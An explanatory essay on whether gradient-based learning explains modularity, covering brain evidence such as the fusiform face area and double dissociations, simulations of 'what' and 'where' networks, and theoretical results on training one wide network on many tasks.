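# Modularity in brains and artificial neural networks: can gradient-based learning explain specialised parts?

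## What are modules, in brains and in artificial networks?

Modularity is the division of a system into parts that do separate jobs. In neuroscience, the idea goes back about two centuries to the Viennese physician Franz Joseph Gall, who held that the mind consists of distinct faculties, each with its own organ in the brain. Scientists have argued ever since about how far he was right. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, provide a new kind of evidence because researchers can train a network and then remove parts to find out what each one did.

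A module is a part of a brain or network that does one job, and changing or damaging it has little effect on other jobs. An old explanation for why brains have modules is that one undivided network would need too much data or time to learn many unrelated tasks, because the tasks would interfere with one another. In 2021 Agarwala and co-authors proved that a single wide network can learn many unrelated tasks together, and they concluded that the general data and time requirements of learning cannot explain why brains are modular. Assessing that conclusion requires defining a few terms, starting with what it means for a network to learn a task.

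### How one network learns two tasks

An artificial neural network consists of units joined by connections. Each unit has a number called its activity, and each connection has a number called its weight, which multiplies the activity passing along it. A unit adds up the weighted activities it receives and converts the total into its own activity by a simple rule, such as "1 if the total reaches a threshold, otherwise 0". Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

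Suppose two input units, x₁ and x₂, stand for two lights (1 for on, 0 for off). Two more inputs, a and b, form the task code, the part of an input that tells a network which task to perform. When a is 1 and b is 0, the network has to answer whether both lights are on (task A). When b is 1 and a is 0, it has to answer whether at least one is on (task B). A single hidden unit can handle both tasks if it switches on whenever

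x₁ + x₂ + b ≥ 2.

On task A, b is 0, so both lights must be on. On task B, b adds 1 to the total, so one light is enough. The two tasks share the whole network in this design. A different network could use two hidden units, one that switches on when x₁ + x₂ + a − b ≥ 3 and another that switches on when x₁ + x₂ − a + 2b ≥ 3. The first can switch on only during task A, and the second only during task B. Both networks answer correctly on all eight possible inputs, so we can't tell from performance alone whether a network has separate parts.

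Nobody sets the weights of a real network by hand. They start at random values, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts them: the procedure draws a small sample of examples, compares the network's outputs with the right answers, and nudges every weight in the direction that most reduces the error. (A hard threshold gives SGD no slope to follow, so practical networks use smoother rules.) For a weight w that runs from a hidden unit with activity h to a simple additive output unit, the change is

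Δw = η × (target − output) × h,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Say the target on a task A example is 1, the output is 0.4, h is 1 and η is 0.1. The weight then rises by 0.06. A calculation known as backpropagation works out the corresponding changes for weights further from the output.

The same hidden unit may also be active on a task B example whose correct answer is 0, in which case the rise of 0.06 pushes that answer in the wrong direction. Interference is this kind of harm to one task from weight changes or activity that serve another. It can be temporary in multitask training, where examples of both tasks are mixed, each with its task code. A later task B example can push the weight back, and over many steps the weights may settle at values that give correct answers on both tasks. A network that learns all its tasks this way, with no built-in division, is called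 a monolithic network.

If there are only eight possible inputs, a network could be trained on all of them. With thirty lights there are more than a billion patterns, so the network has to produce correct outputs for patterns it wasn't trained on. The number of training examples it needs to reach a given accuracy is its sample complexity. Computing time is a separate requirement, since a learner might need few examples but many updates.

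### Wiring and function can come apart

"Modular" can refer to either of two properties of a network. Structural modularity means that units form groups, with dense connections within each group and sparse connections between groups. Functional specialisation means that different units or regions matter for different tasks, however they are wired.

The network with two hidden units has functional specialisation without structural modularity. Every input connects to both hidden units, and both feed the same output, so a map of the connections would show no groups. But silencing one unit stops the network from performing task A and leaves task B unaffected, because the weights from the task code switch each unit off during the other unit's task.

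In the reverse case, a network has modular wiring but its modules don't specialise. One example has two clusters of four hidden units, with dense connections inside each cluster and a single link between them. Both clusters receive both lights and the whole task code, and each learns both tasks, so each is a spare copy of the other. Silencing either one impairs both tasks equally or impairs neither. Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman later tested in trained networks how strongly this kind of structure leads parts to specialise.

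So we need separate evidence to establish that parts are specialised and that the wiring falls into groups. Arguments about one often use evidence about the other.

### Fodor's stricter notion

Philosophers and psychologists often mean something narrower by "module", following Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists Fodor's nine marks of a modular system. A Fodorian module deals with a narrow domain, runs automatically and fast, produces fairly simple outputs, and cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind. The rest of the mind cannot access its intermediate steps. It also has a fixed place in the brain, breaks down in characteristic ways, and develops on a characteristic schedule, largely from innate causes. To count as a module, a system needs most of these marks to an appreciable degree,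 and some matter more than others.

According to the philosopher Samuels (2026), in *Modularity*, the two most important marks of a module are domain specificity and informational encapsulation. A domain-specific system can process only certain kinds of input, and an encapsulated system can use only limited other information while processing its input. The usual illustration of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, as though the visual system could not use what the person knows.

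Fodor thought that perception and language had modules of this kind and that reasoning did not. Evolutionary psychologists later claimed that the whole mind is modular, but they were using a looser definition. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition*, treat functional specialisation as central and encapsulation as optional. Some of the disagreement over "massive modularity" is therefore about what "module" means.

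The looser sense is the relevant one for artificial networks. A part that acquired its job through SGD is not innate, and it may receive signals from the entire network, so it would fail at least one of Fodor's criteria, and often two. Similarly, evidence that beliefs influence vision counts against Fodorian modules but leaves open whether some patch of cortex has one main job.

### Regions, populations and single neurons

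A claim about modules also needs to specify a scale, which may be whole brain regions, sub-populations of neurons intermingled within a region, or single neurons. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare methods for interpreting brains and artificial networks, argue that understanding either kind of system requires studying it at several levels, including the map of connections, the joint activity of populations and the responses of individual cells.

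Whether a brain or network looks modular can depend on the scale at which it is examined. A region that contributes to five tasks might contain five separate populations of neurons, one for each task, or a single population in which every neuron contributes to all five. Brain scans resolve detail down to about a millimetre, and a cubic millimetre of cortex holds tens of thousands of neurons, so an ordinary scan could show the same general-purpose region in both cases.

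### The fusiform face area

The best-studied candidate for a module at the scale of regions is the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain, just above the cerebellum. Researchers find it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the local rise in blood flow that accompanies neural activity. A volunteer looks at faces and objects during a short "localiser" scan, and researchers define the area as the part of the middle fusiform gyrus that responds significantly more to the faces. They then measure how the area responds to new kinds of picture. This step requires fresh data because some points may have favoured faces partly by chance in the first scan, so reusing that scan would exaggerate the preference.

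The neuroscientist Kanwisher (2010), in *Functional specificity in the human brain*, argued that this area is highly specialised. It is found in nearly every healthy person and responds about twice as strongly to faces as to anything else, for example with a 2% rise in signal over baseline against a 1% rise. It also responds to cartoon faces and cat faces, and its activity on a given trial correlates with success at detecting or identifying a face. Kanwisher also distinguished between two findings that many imaging studies blur together, that faces activate this region more than other regions and that this region responds more to faces than to other things. Only the second bears on whether the region has a special job.

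Imaging shows which regions are active during a task, but a region can be active without being necessary, so brain damage is better evidence of necessity. Lesions in roughly this location can cause prosopagnosia, in which a person cannot recognise faces but other vision survives. Kanwisher notes that clean cases are rare, because a stroke or injury seldom destroys exactly one functional region.

Later work has made the fusiform face area look less like a single unit. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) examined 1,053 people and found two separate face-selective patches in about 69% of hemispheres (*Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants*). Other face-selective patches lie further back and further forward, and they affect one another. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation*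 reports that, in a patient with electrodes implanted deep in the brain, stimulating any of four face-selective sites reduced face selectivity at distant ones, including some in the opposite hemisphere. *Trial-by-trial fMRI-neurofeedback dissociates fusiform and occipital contributions to face detection and recognition* reports that people recognised faces fastest when activity rose in both the fusiform area and the occipital face area, which lies further back. A face module, if there is one, is therefore probably a set of patches that work together. This fits the definition of a module as long as disturbing the set has little effect on other abilities.

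### Double dissociation and its limits

The classic test for separate parts compares what patients can and can't do after brain injuries. If an injury ruins a person's ability to do task II but spares task I, it may have hit a part devoted to task II. Or task II may just be harder, so damage to a system that both tasks share would affect it first. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger standard, double dissociation, in which one patient fails task II but manages task I, and a second patient, with damage in a different place, shows the reverse. Difficulty alone can't explain both patients, because each task would have to be harder than the other.

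Teuber spoke of "conclusive proof", which was too strong. The philosopher Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, treats the inference from double dissociation as an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation can overturn. The inference also assumes that injury removes components without reorganising the rest, and that healthy people share the same mental architecture.

Chater argues in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that a double dissociation can arise without two separate systems, and uses digestion as an analogy. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, while another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. This doesn't show that people have separate systems for digesting prawns and peanuts. Nearly all the machinery is common to both, and damage to the small part that differs can produce an extreme dissociation. Chater extends the warning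 to fMRI, where two tasks can activate different spots even though they share most of their machinery.

Artificial networks allow a direct test, because the experimenter knows their structure. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) trained small networks to map the spelling of 80 words onto their meanings. Fifty-one units coded letters and 113 coded features of meaning, with no hidden layer between them, and the meaning units also connected to one another. After 25 passes through the word list, the networks did equally well on concrete words such as BED and abstract ones such as LOSS. They then made 100 copies to simulate patients, and damaged them by deleting between 10% and 80% of the connections at random.

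When they cut connections from letters to meanings, most copies did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones. But at every level of damage some copies showed the opposite pattern, so random damage to one set of connections could produce a double dissociation. David Plaut had reported the same effect in a more elaborate network in 1995. When they cut the connections among the meaning units instead, almost every copy did worse on concrete words, so even this very simple network had developed some division of labour.

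These simulated deficits are differences of degree. Both kinds of word suffered, one more than the other, and among 100 patients a few are likely to fall at each extreme. Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes the same point about a single-mechanism network, whose apparent dissociations were the tails of a bell curve. It is also uncertain how far results from small networks carry over to large ones, a question addressed in Bullinaria and Chater's *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*. In a large network with widely spread representations, random damage should affect all tasks more evenly.

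If these dissociations arose by chance, patients' deficits would have little to do with where their injuries were. Chance becomes a poor explanation if damage in one location keeps impairing face recognition and damage in another keeps impairing something else, patient after patient. Davies likewise argues that lesion location can add to the value of a double dissociation as evidence. A consistent pattern across patients, backed by imaging, is much stronger evidence for modules than a single striking pair of patients, which is weak evidence on its own. Opinion remains divided, and *The modular mind and psychiatry*, from 2025, still presents clinical dissociations as compelling support for mental modules.

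### How modular is the brain?

The main challenge to the view that the brain is strongly modular is neural reuse, the thesis that most regions take part in many different tasks. Michael Anderson, its best-known defender, argues that mental systems do not map one-to-one onto brain structures. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include Broca's area and the fusiform face area. Researchers once thought Broca's area was dedicated to producing speech, but it also plays a role in recognising actions and imagining movements. The fusiform face area responds to cars and birds as well as faces.

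Kanwisher rejects the proposal, drawn from responses to cars and birds, that the face area serves expertise in general. She points out that, with high-resolution methods, no non-face object had produced more than half the area's response to faces. The two sides' findings are compatible, because a region can respond twice as much to faces as to cars and still respond to cars. They disagree about whether the weaker response contributes to recognising cars. Activation data cannot settle that; one would have to disturb the region and check whether car recognition gets worse.

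Some brain regions do not appear to be specialised. A 14-minute scan described in *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* picks out areas that respond to cognitive demand whatever the task. In the same person, it also picks out areas for faces, scenes, bodies, written words, speech, language and reasoning about other people's minds.

At the scale of single cells, the difficulty is mixed selectivity, in which one neuron responds to a combination of several variables or tasks. The shared hidden unit in the two-lights network is a simple example. Whether it switches on depends on the lights and the task code together, so it can't be assigned to one task, and silencing it ruins both. Neurophysiologists have described such neurons mainly in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Where most neurons are like this, it is a mistake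 to look for neurons with a single job, although the region as a whole could still have a narrower job than its neighbours.

All this makes it unlikely that every brain region has exactly one function. Kanwisher claimed only that "at least a few" regions are highly specialised, and the evidence for that is good. An explanation of brain modularity should therefore account for both some sharply selective regions and some very general ones.

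### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about why brains are modular tend to run together three questions.

The learnability explanation says that brains are modular because an undivided network would need too much data or time to learn all their tasks. It assumes that any learner must be modular to learn many tasks with a practical amount of data and time. Whether that is true is a question for mathematics and computer science. One monolithic network that learns the tasks within those limits would be enough to refute this universal claim, but it would not show that modules never reduce the data or time needed.

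Researchers test whether gradient-based learning produces specialised parts by training networks and examining their parts, often by ablation, which is silencing or replacing the activity of chosen units to see which abilities decline. Networks trained on both faces and objects are a prominent test case. Learning could produce modules even if they are unnecessary. For example, the two-lights problem has two correct solutions, one shared and one divided, and SGD might favour the divided one for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

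Whether gradient-based learning produced the modules in brains is a question about biological history, and results from artificial networks alone cannot settle it. Brains may not learn by anything like gradient descent. Their regions might have become specialised because of genes, the way brains grow, the resources that long connections require, or what infants happen to look at. In 2010, Kanwisher still listed as unanswered the question of how genes and experience contribute to forming the face area and its neighbours.

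## Does learning two tasks in one network slow learning down?

The learnability explanation rests on interference between tasks that share hidden units. Researchers have mostly studied this in small networks with two tasks, where they can directly compare shared and separate hidden units. Whether sharing slows learning depends on the training rule, the tasks, and the number of connections allowed.

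### A conflict at one hidden unit

Suppose a network performs two tasks at once on the same input and has separate output units for each. One hidden unit feeds a task A output through a weight of 0.8 and a task B output through a weight of 0.5. On some example the A output is 0.5 too low and the B output is 0.6 too high. More activity in the hidden unit would raise both outputs, which would help task A and hurt task B. Backpropagation multiplies each error by the weight that leads to it and adds the results:

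(0.5 × 0.8) + (−0.6 × 0.5) = 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10.

If an input has activity 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight from that input into the hidden unit rises by 0.01, ignoring the slope of the unit's activation function. The weight would rise by 0.04 if the unit served only task A, and fall by 0.03 if it served only task B. Sharing the unit therefore cuts the change for task A to a quarter and moves the weight in the wrong direction for task B.

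The conflict affects only the weights that lead into the hidden unit. Each weight leading out of it goes to a single output, and only that output's error changes it. A designer can therefore remove the conflict by splitting the hidden layer, so that some hidden units feed only the A outputs and the rest feed only the B outputs. Each weight is then used for only one task. Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000), in *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*, call such connections "proprietary" to their task.

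A drawback of splitting is that each task can use only some of the hidden units. Sharing can speed learning up. If the B output in the example had been 0.6 too low, the two contributions would have added up to 0.70, and the weight would have moved faster than with either task alone. Whether sharing slows learning overall depends on how often the tasks agree and how well the network recovers when they don't.

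David Plaut and Geoffrey Hinton described this conflict in 1987 and called it "cross-talk". In 2023, *Modular Deep Learning* still listed interference between tasks as a weakness of training one large pre-trained model on several tasks at once.

### What and where

The standard test problem comes from vision. In primates, one pathway runs into the temporal lobe and identifies objects, while another runs into the parietal lobe and processes their locations. In *Why are "What" and "Where" Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989) explored whether a divided system might learn better. Their networks received images on a 5 by 5 grid, a crude retina. Each of nine shapes, made of five filled cells within a 3 by 3 square, could appear in nine positions, giving 81 images. For every image, the network had to indicate the shape on nine output units ("what") and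 the position on another nine ("where").

The networks had 25 inputs, 18 hidden units and 18 outputs. In some networks every hidden unit fed all the outputs, while in others one group of hidden units fed only the "what" outputs and the rest only the "where" outputs. The best division gave 14 hidden units to "what", the harder task, and 4 to "where". This network learned much better than the undivided one, although it had fewer connections (612 compared with 774).

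Rueckl and colleagues reported that dividing the hidden units improved learning "only under some circumstances", namely when each group had enough units for its task. O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues (1990), in *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties*, likewise attribute the benefit to splitting the units in the right proportion. Whatever sets the proportion in a brain would have to get it roughly right before the advantage appeared.

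The experiment measured training time, not sample complexity. The networks trained on all 81 possible images, so there were no new images on which separate hidden units could have improved accuracy.

### Gated experts

Rueckl and colleagues chose the division themselves. In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto published a system that learned its own division. It contained several "expert" networks and a "gating" network that set how much each expert contributed to the answer.

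Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, describe a refined version. For each input, the gate assigns every expert i a share gᵢ, with all the shares positive and adding up to 1. The system's output is the average of the experts' outputs, weighted by these shares. During training, a second quantity measures how well each expert did on the example:

rᵢ = gᵢ exp(−eᵢ/2σ²) / Σⱼ gⱼ exp(−eⱼ/2σ²),

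where eᵢ is expert i's squared error and σ² is a constant that sets the scale (in the full system each expert has its own). Each expert then corrects its own error in proportion to rᵢ, and the gate shifts gᵢ towards rᵢ.

Suppose two experts start with equal shares of 0.5, their squared errors are 0.2 and 1.0, and σ² is 0.2. The formula gives r₁ = 0.88 and r₂ = 0.12, so the better expert does most of the learning on this example, and the gate will give it a larger share for similar inputs. Over many examples, a small early lead grows until typically only one expert learns from each kind of example.

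Jacobs and Jordan trained a system of three expert networks, with 36, 18 and no hidden units, on the what-and-where images. At each step, a task code specified either "what" or "where". The "where" task is linearly separable, meaning a network can solve it without hidden units, so the simplest expert was sufficient for it. In every run, the system matched each task to an expert of suitable complexity. The expert with no hidden units took over "where", and one of the larger two took over "what".

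In a second test, the system learned to move a simulated two-joint robot arm that carried loads of different masses. It received a label identifying each load but not its mass. Six gated experts learned significantly faster than a single network, and different experts came to handle light, medium and heavy loads.

Supporters of gated experts claimed four advantages: faster learning, less cross-talk, less forgetting of earlier tasks, and better generalisation to new inputs. The robot result supports the first. But the system is weaker evidence that learning in general favours modules, because its training rule makes the experts compete. One of the larger experts could have learned both visual tasks, but Jacobs and Jordan classed that solution as unsatisfactory because it didn't divide the labour. The gate also received the task code directly, so it didn't have to learn that there were two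 tasks.

### Letting the wiring evolve

A fairer test would allow both shared and separate hidden units and see which work better. Several groups ran such tests with simulated evolution, in which a program creates a population of networks, trains each one, and produces a new generation from the most successful.

Di Ferdinando and colleagues gave each network 18 hidden units, each with a gene that determined whether it fed the "what" outputs, the "where" outputs or both. When the networks inherited their weights as well as their wiring, the total error was still about 40 after 10,000 generations, most of it on "what". Early generations had been selected for doing well on the easier "where" task and gave it too many hidden units, which later mutations could not undo. When networks inherited only the wiring and learned their weights by backpropagation, the error fell to 1.6. The average network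 then had 12.2 units for "what", 4.7 for "where" and 1.1 for both, close to the division that had worked best in 1989.

In *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (2001), the computer scientist John Bullinaria found that modular networks evolved under squared error, the measure that Rueckl and colleagues had used. Under cross-entropy, another standard measure of error, non-modular networks evolved, and they learned better. The squared-error result was also fragile at first, because with 36 hidden units instead of 18, a different random seed could change whether modules appeared.

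Bullinaria's *To Modularize or Not To Modularize?* reports that, in a later set of runs, the fastest networks needed about 19 simulated years to master both tasks with squared error and about 10 with cross-entropy. A simulated year was two passes through the images.

The fullest study, Bullinaria's *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* (2007), used populations of 100 networks, at first with 32 hidden units each. Every network had three blocks of hidden units: N₁ units that fed only the "what" outputs, N₂ that fed only the "where" outputs, and N₁₂ that fed both. A network was fully modular if N₁₂ evolved to zero, and fully shared if N₁ and N₂ both did.

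Each network inherited 14 numbers. Two set the sizes of the blocks, four set the learning rates in different parts of the network, and eight set the ranges of its random starting weights. Networks did not inherit what their parents had learned. Fitness was learning speed, measured as the number of passes through the 81 images before the network classified all of them correctly. The fittest half of each generation produced the next. Half of the children copied one parent's numbers, and the other half mixed two parents' numbers with random mutations. Bullinaria ran the process ten times for each training rule.

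Squared error again produced purely modular networks, with most of the hidden units assigned to the "what" task. Cross-entropy produced purely shared networks, which learned significantly faster. He then repeated the evolution with the wiring fixed to the opposite type, letting the learning rates and starting weights adapt to it. Every training rule did worse. But cross-entropy with modular wiring still beat squared error with either type of wiring, so the training rule mattered more than the wiring.

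### Why squared error favours modules

The difference comes from one factor in the weight update. These networks used sigmoid output units, which convert a total input z into an activity o between 0 and 1:

o = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The slope of this curve is o(1 − o). The curve is steepest at o = 0.5, where the slope is 0.25, and nearly flat when o is close to 0 or 1.

For a target t, the squared error is E = ½(t − o)². To find how E changes with a weight w from a hidden unit with activity h, we multiply three rates of change: that of E with o, which is −(t − o); that of o with z, which is o(1 − o); and that of z with w, which is h. Gradient descent moves the weight the opposite way, so

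Δw = η h (t − o) o(1 − o).

Cross-entropy measures error as E = −[t ln o + (1 − t) ln(1 − o)]. Its rate of change with o is −(t − o)/[o(1 − o)]. The denominator cancels the slope of the sigmoid, which leaves

Δw = η h (t − o).

An output with a target of 1 and an activity of 0.01 is confidently wrong, with an error of 0.99. Cross-entropy uses the full error as the correction. Squared error multiplies it by 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, which gives a correction of about 0.0098, roughly 100 times smaller. An undecided output of 0.5 has a smaller error, but its squared-error correction is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, about 13 times larger than the correction for the confidently wrong output.

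In multitask learning, conflicting updates can push an output to the wrong end of its sigmoid curve. Under cross-entropy, the next few examples pull it back, but under squared error it can stay there for a long time. Separate hidden units prevent many of these errors, so they help more under squared error, where recovery is slower.

Bullinaria tested two variants of squared error relevant to this explanation. One replaces the targets 0 and 1 with 0.1 and 0.9, as Rueckl and colleagues had done, to keep outputs away from the flat ends of the curve. The other adds 0.1 to the factor o(1 − o) so that it never falls to zero.

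| Training rule | Factor applied to the error at o = 0.01 | Wiring that evolved | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, targets 0 and 1 | 0.0099 | Modular | Slowest |
| Squared error, targets 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.0099 | Modular | Third |
| Squared error with 0.1 added to the factor | 0.1099 | Shared | Second, close to cross-entropy |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | Shared | Fastest |

The third rule is the most informative because it still uses squared error and corrects only the vanishing factor. That change alone switched the evolved wiring from modular to shared.

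The results in *Task-dependent evolution of modularity in neural networks* (Hüsken, Igel and Toussaint, 2002) fit this account less well. The study evolved networks for two tasks with separate inputs, three for each task. Networks evolved to learn fast had more modular wiring than networks evolved to be accurate after a fixed period of training, and the wiring was most modular when the tasks changed in every generation. The accurate networks separated the tasks functionally instead, by shrinking the weights that crossed between them.

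With sigmoid outputs, these results held for squared error with targets of 0.1 and 0.9 but not for cross-entropy, as one would expect from Bullinaria's account. They also didn't hold for squared error with targets of 0 and 1, where his own networks did become modular. Hüsken and colleagues suggest that this was because a sigmoid can never quite reach 0 or 1, so the weights kept growing, to sizes orders of magnitude larger than in their other runs. The discrepancy may also come from their training method, a form of Rprop. It bases the size of each step on whether the slope keeps the same sign and ignores how steep it is, so a tiny o(1 − o) should matter less. The vanishing factor explains Bullinaria's networks well, but it probably isn't the only way a training rule affects wiring.

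### When the training rule evolves too

If squared error handles interference badly, evolution might improve the training rule instead of dividing the network. Bullinaria allowed for this by adding one more inherited number, μ, which mixed the two measures of error:

Δw = η h (t − o) [(1 − μ) o(1 − o) + μ].

Setting μ to 0 gives squared error, and 1 gives cross-entropy. In populations of networks with 36 hidden units, μ evolved to almost exactly 1 and the wiring became fully shared. The networks learned all 81 images in about 18 passes. The wiring stayed shared at every network size tested, from 9 hidden units, the minimum for the task, to 1,000.

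On the what-and-where task, then, the advantage that Rueckl and colleagues found for divided networks depended on a poor training rule. With a better rule, one undivided network learned both tasks sooner than the divided networks did. This counts against the learnability explanation in its general form.

### Tasks that require generalisation

Memorising 81 images is unlike most of what animals have to learn, so Bullinaria turned to tasks with an endless supply of new examples. Each example was a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, which might represent two measurable features of an animal. The network had to classify each example in two ways, such as edible or not and dangerous or not. Examples arrived in blocks of 400, and the network answered each one before training on it. Fitness was the number of blocks the network needed before it got a whole block right. Because the examples were always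 new, a faster learner in these runs also needed less data.

Evolution again favoured cross-entropy, but the wiring now depended on the tasks. Shared networks evolved when a two-class problem was paired with a three-class problem, while modular networks evolved for a pair of two-class problems, even though every connection was available. Bullinaria adds in *The Importance of Neurophysiological Constraints for Modelling the Emergence of Modularity* that the modular networks evolved reliably only with 200 or more hidden units. Smaller networks often evolved some shared units.

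The second pair of tasks is the best evidence in these studies that modules help learning, because neither a bad training rule nor a shortage of connections can explain the advantage. But there was no simple way to predict which tasks would behave like this. The outcome depended on how the two classifications overlapped, how their difficulties compared, how complex the boundaries between classes were, and how many classes there were.

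### Limited connections

Brains cannot connect every neuron to every other, because the fibres would take up too much space. Bullinaria therefore capped the fraction of possible connections a network could have between its layers. He ignored connection length, since a preference for short connections might be a consequence of modularity rather than a cause.

On the what-and-where task, with 72 hidden units, the evolved networks met the cap by converting shared hidden units into single-task ones rather than by removing connections at random. The number of shared units fell almost in a straight line as the cap tightened. It reached about zero when half of the connections remained, and the networks stayed modular below that point. Networks evolved on the pair of classification tasks that had favoured sharing followed the same pattern, while those evolved on the pair that had favoured modules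 stayed modular throughout.

Bullinaria also removed the cap from networks that had evolved on the first pair of classification tasks with connections capped at one half. Shared wiring immediately became better than modules again, even though all the other inherited parameters had adapted to scarce connections. For these tasks, the shortage of connections itself gave modules their advantage.

The figure of one half follows from simple arithmetic. If two tasks have equally many outputs and a fraction s of the hidden units is shared, the network uses

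f = (1 + s)/2

of the possible connections from hidden units to outputs. A fully shared network uses all of them and a fully split one uses exactly half. At a cap of three quarters, a network can keep half of its hidden units shared without any random losses, which is roughly what evolved. With ten equal tasks, complete separation would use only a tenth of the connections, so one half is not a general threshold that we can carry over to brains. Brains would fall below either figure, since a human neuron connects to thousands of others out of tens of billions.

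The set-up may also have favoured modules somewhat, because a network that didn't separate the tasks could only leave hidden units unused or lose connections at random. A network that could prune its least useful connections instead might keep more sharing between the tasks under the same cap.

### Is this a learning advantage or a wiring advantage?

Bullinaria concluded that we can understand the emergence of modules in brains "simply in terms of learning advantages in neural systems", if we take physical limits into account. He acknowledged that without the limit on connections, evolution could be expected to find a training rule that copes with interference, and modules would then offer no learning advantage on tasks like what-and-where. He also thought it unlikely that brains learn by anything much like his simplified gradient descent. The connection limit made this less of a concern,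 because modules evolved for every task pair and training rule he had studied when connectivity was below one half.

His conclusion is reasonable for these networks, but it is much weaker than the learnability explanation. Fitness was learning speed, so the modules did evolve because they sped up learning. But on two of the three task pairs, they sped it up only because connections were scarce, and an undivided network with enough connections would have learned faster. A biologist could just as well call this a wiring explanation, in which scarce wiring limits learning speed.

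The differences were also modest. Undivided networks learned both tasks in all of these studies, and the gap between the best systems under the two measures of error was about a factor of two. The learnability explanation requires a slowdown large enough to make undivided learning impractical, perhaps one that grows steeply as tasks are added. Simulations with two tasks cannot measure that growth, but theorems that Agarwala and co-authors proved in 2021 address it.

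## What has been proved about learning many tasks in one network?

Robert Jacobs and co-workers warned in 1991 that some combinations of unrelated tasks could fundamentally impair a single network trained on all of them. In *One Network Fits All?*, Agarwala, Das and colleagues (2021) proved that this cannot happen for a broad family of tasks, provided each input clearly marks its task. Their bounds on the data needed are much larger when the network has to work out the task from a complicated code.

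### One function for every task

Each input has two parts, the data x and the task code c. There are k tasks, and task i has its own code c⁽ⁱ⁾ and its own correct function fᵢ. The network receives c and x joined together, and it has to learn a single function g such that

g(c⁽ⁱ⁾; x) = fᵢ(x) for every task i.

If task 1 is addition and task 2 is multiplication, the numbers 3 and 4 should give 7 with the code for task 1 and 12 with the code for task 2. The network performs one task at a time, using the same output units for all tasks. Most of the what-and-where networks instead had separate outputs for each task and performed both tasks at once.

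The training examples for all the tasks come in one mixed data set. Nobody tells the network which inputs make up the code or what the code means, so it has to learn the codes and the tasks together. The code can be one-hot, with one input unit per task and only one unit switched on at a time. Codes can also be noisy points scattered around a centre, or each task may occupy a different region of the input space without an explicit code.

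Mathematicians already knew that a wide enough network can represent almost any such g, but SGD cannot always find the right weights from a reasonable number of examples. For example, g could be a universal circuit, which treats the code as a computer program and runs it on x. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method can learn that function efficiently, so any positive result has to restrict the tasks.

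### Very wide networks and the lazy regime

The proofs concern networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, each of which outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Such networks are hard to analyse because changing one hidden unit affects how useful every other unit is.

Making the network extremely wide removes most of this difficulty. When a huge number of hidden units contribute to an output, small changes in each can add up to a large change in the output. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses a limit on each unit's change that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of hidden units. With a hundred times as many units, the limit for each is a tenth as large.

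Over such short distances a straight line is a good approximation to the network:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Here θ is the list of all the weights, θ₀ is the list of their starting values, and ∇f lists how much the output changes per small change in each weight. These slopes stay almost constant during training, so they act as fixed features of the input, and SGD only has to find a good way to combine them. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) showed that in the limit of infinite width, training depends on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs:

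K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

This is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how far a training step on input x′ moves the output for input x. For a ReLU network that trains only its hidden layer, and inputs of length 1, Arora and colleagues use the formula

K(x, x′) = (x · x′)(π − arccos(x · x′)) / 2π.

The kernel is 1/2 for an input paired with itself, 1/6 for two inputs 60 degrees apart, and 0 for two inputs at right angles.

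We can use the kernel to calculate interference exactly. Suppose two training examples come from different tasks, their inputs are 60 degrees apart, and their correct answers are +1 and −1. Both outputs start at 0 and the learning rate is 1. In one step, the first output rises by 1/2 because of its own error and falls by 1/6 because of the other example's error, for a net rise of 1/3. The second output falls by the same amount. Both errors shrink by a third at every step, and after ten steps less than 2% of the error remains. If the inputs were at right angles, the errors would halve at every step, and about 0.1% would remain after ten steps.

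So interference slows training here without stopping it. The same is true for any number of examples, provided the network is wide enough and no two inputs are parallel. Training then brings the error on the training examples down to zero whatever the correct answers are, even if the tasks conflict. Conflicts can still increase the number of examples the network needs to do well on new inputs.

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) called training "lazy" when the model behaves like its linear approximation. Hidden features barely change in the lazy regime, while training in the rich regime reshapes them to fit the tasks. The regime depends on the scale of the starting weights and the learning rate as well as on width, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026). *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) points out that some infinitely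 wide networks are not lazy and can outperform the lazy ones.

Rich training can need much less data when the starting features suit the task poorly. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), networks judged whether two symbols were the same. Rich networks learned the general relation, whereas lazy ones relied on statistical associations and needed a lot of training data. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) adds that lazy theory does not fully explain how well networks with standard starting weights generalise.

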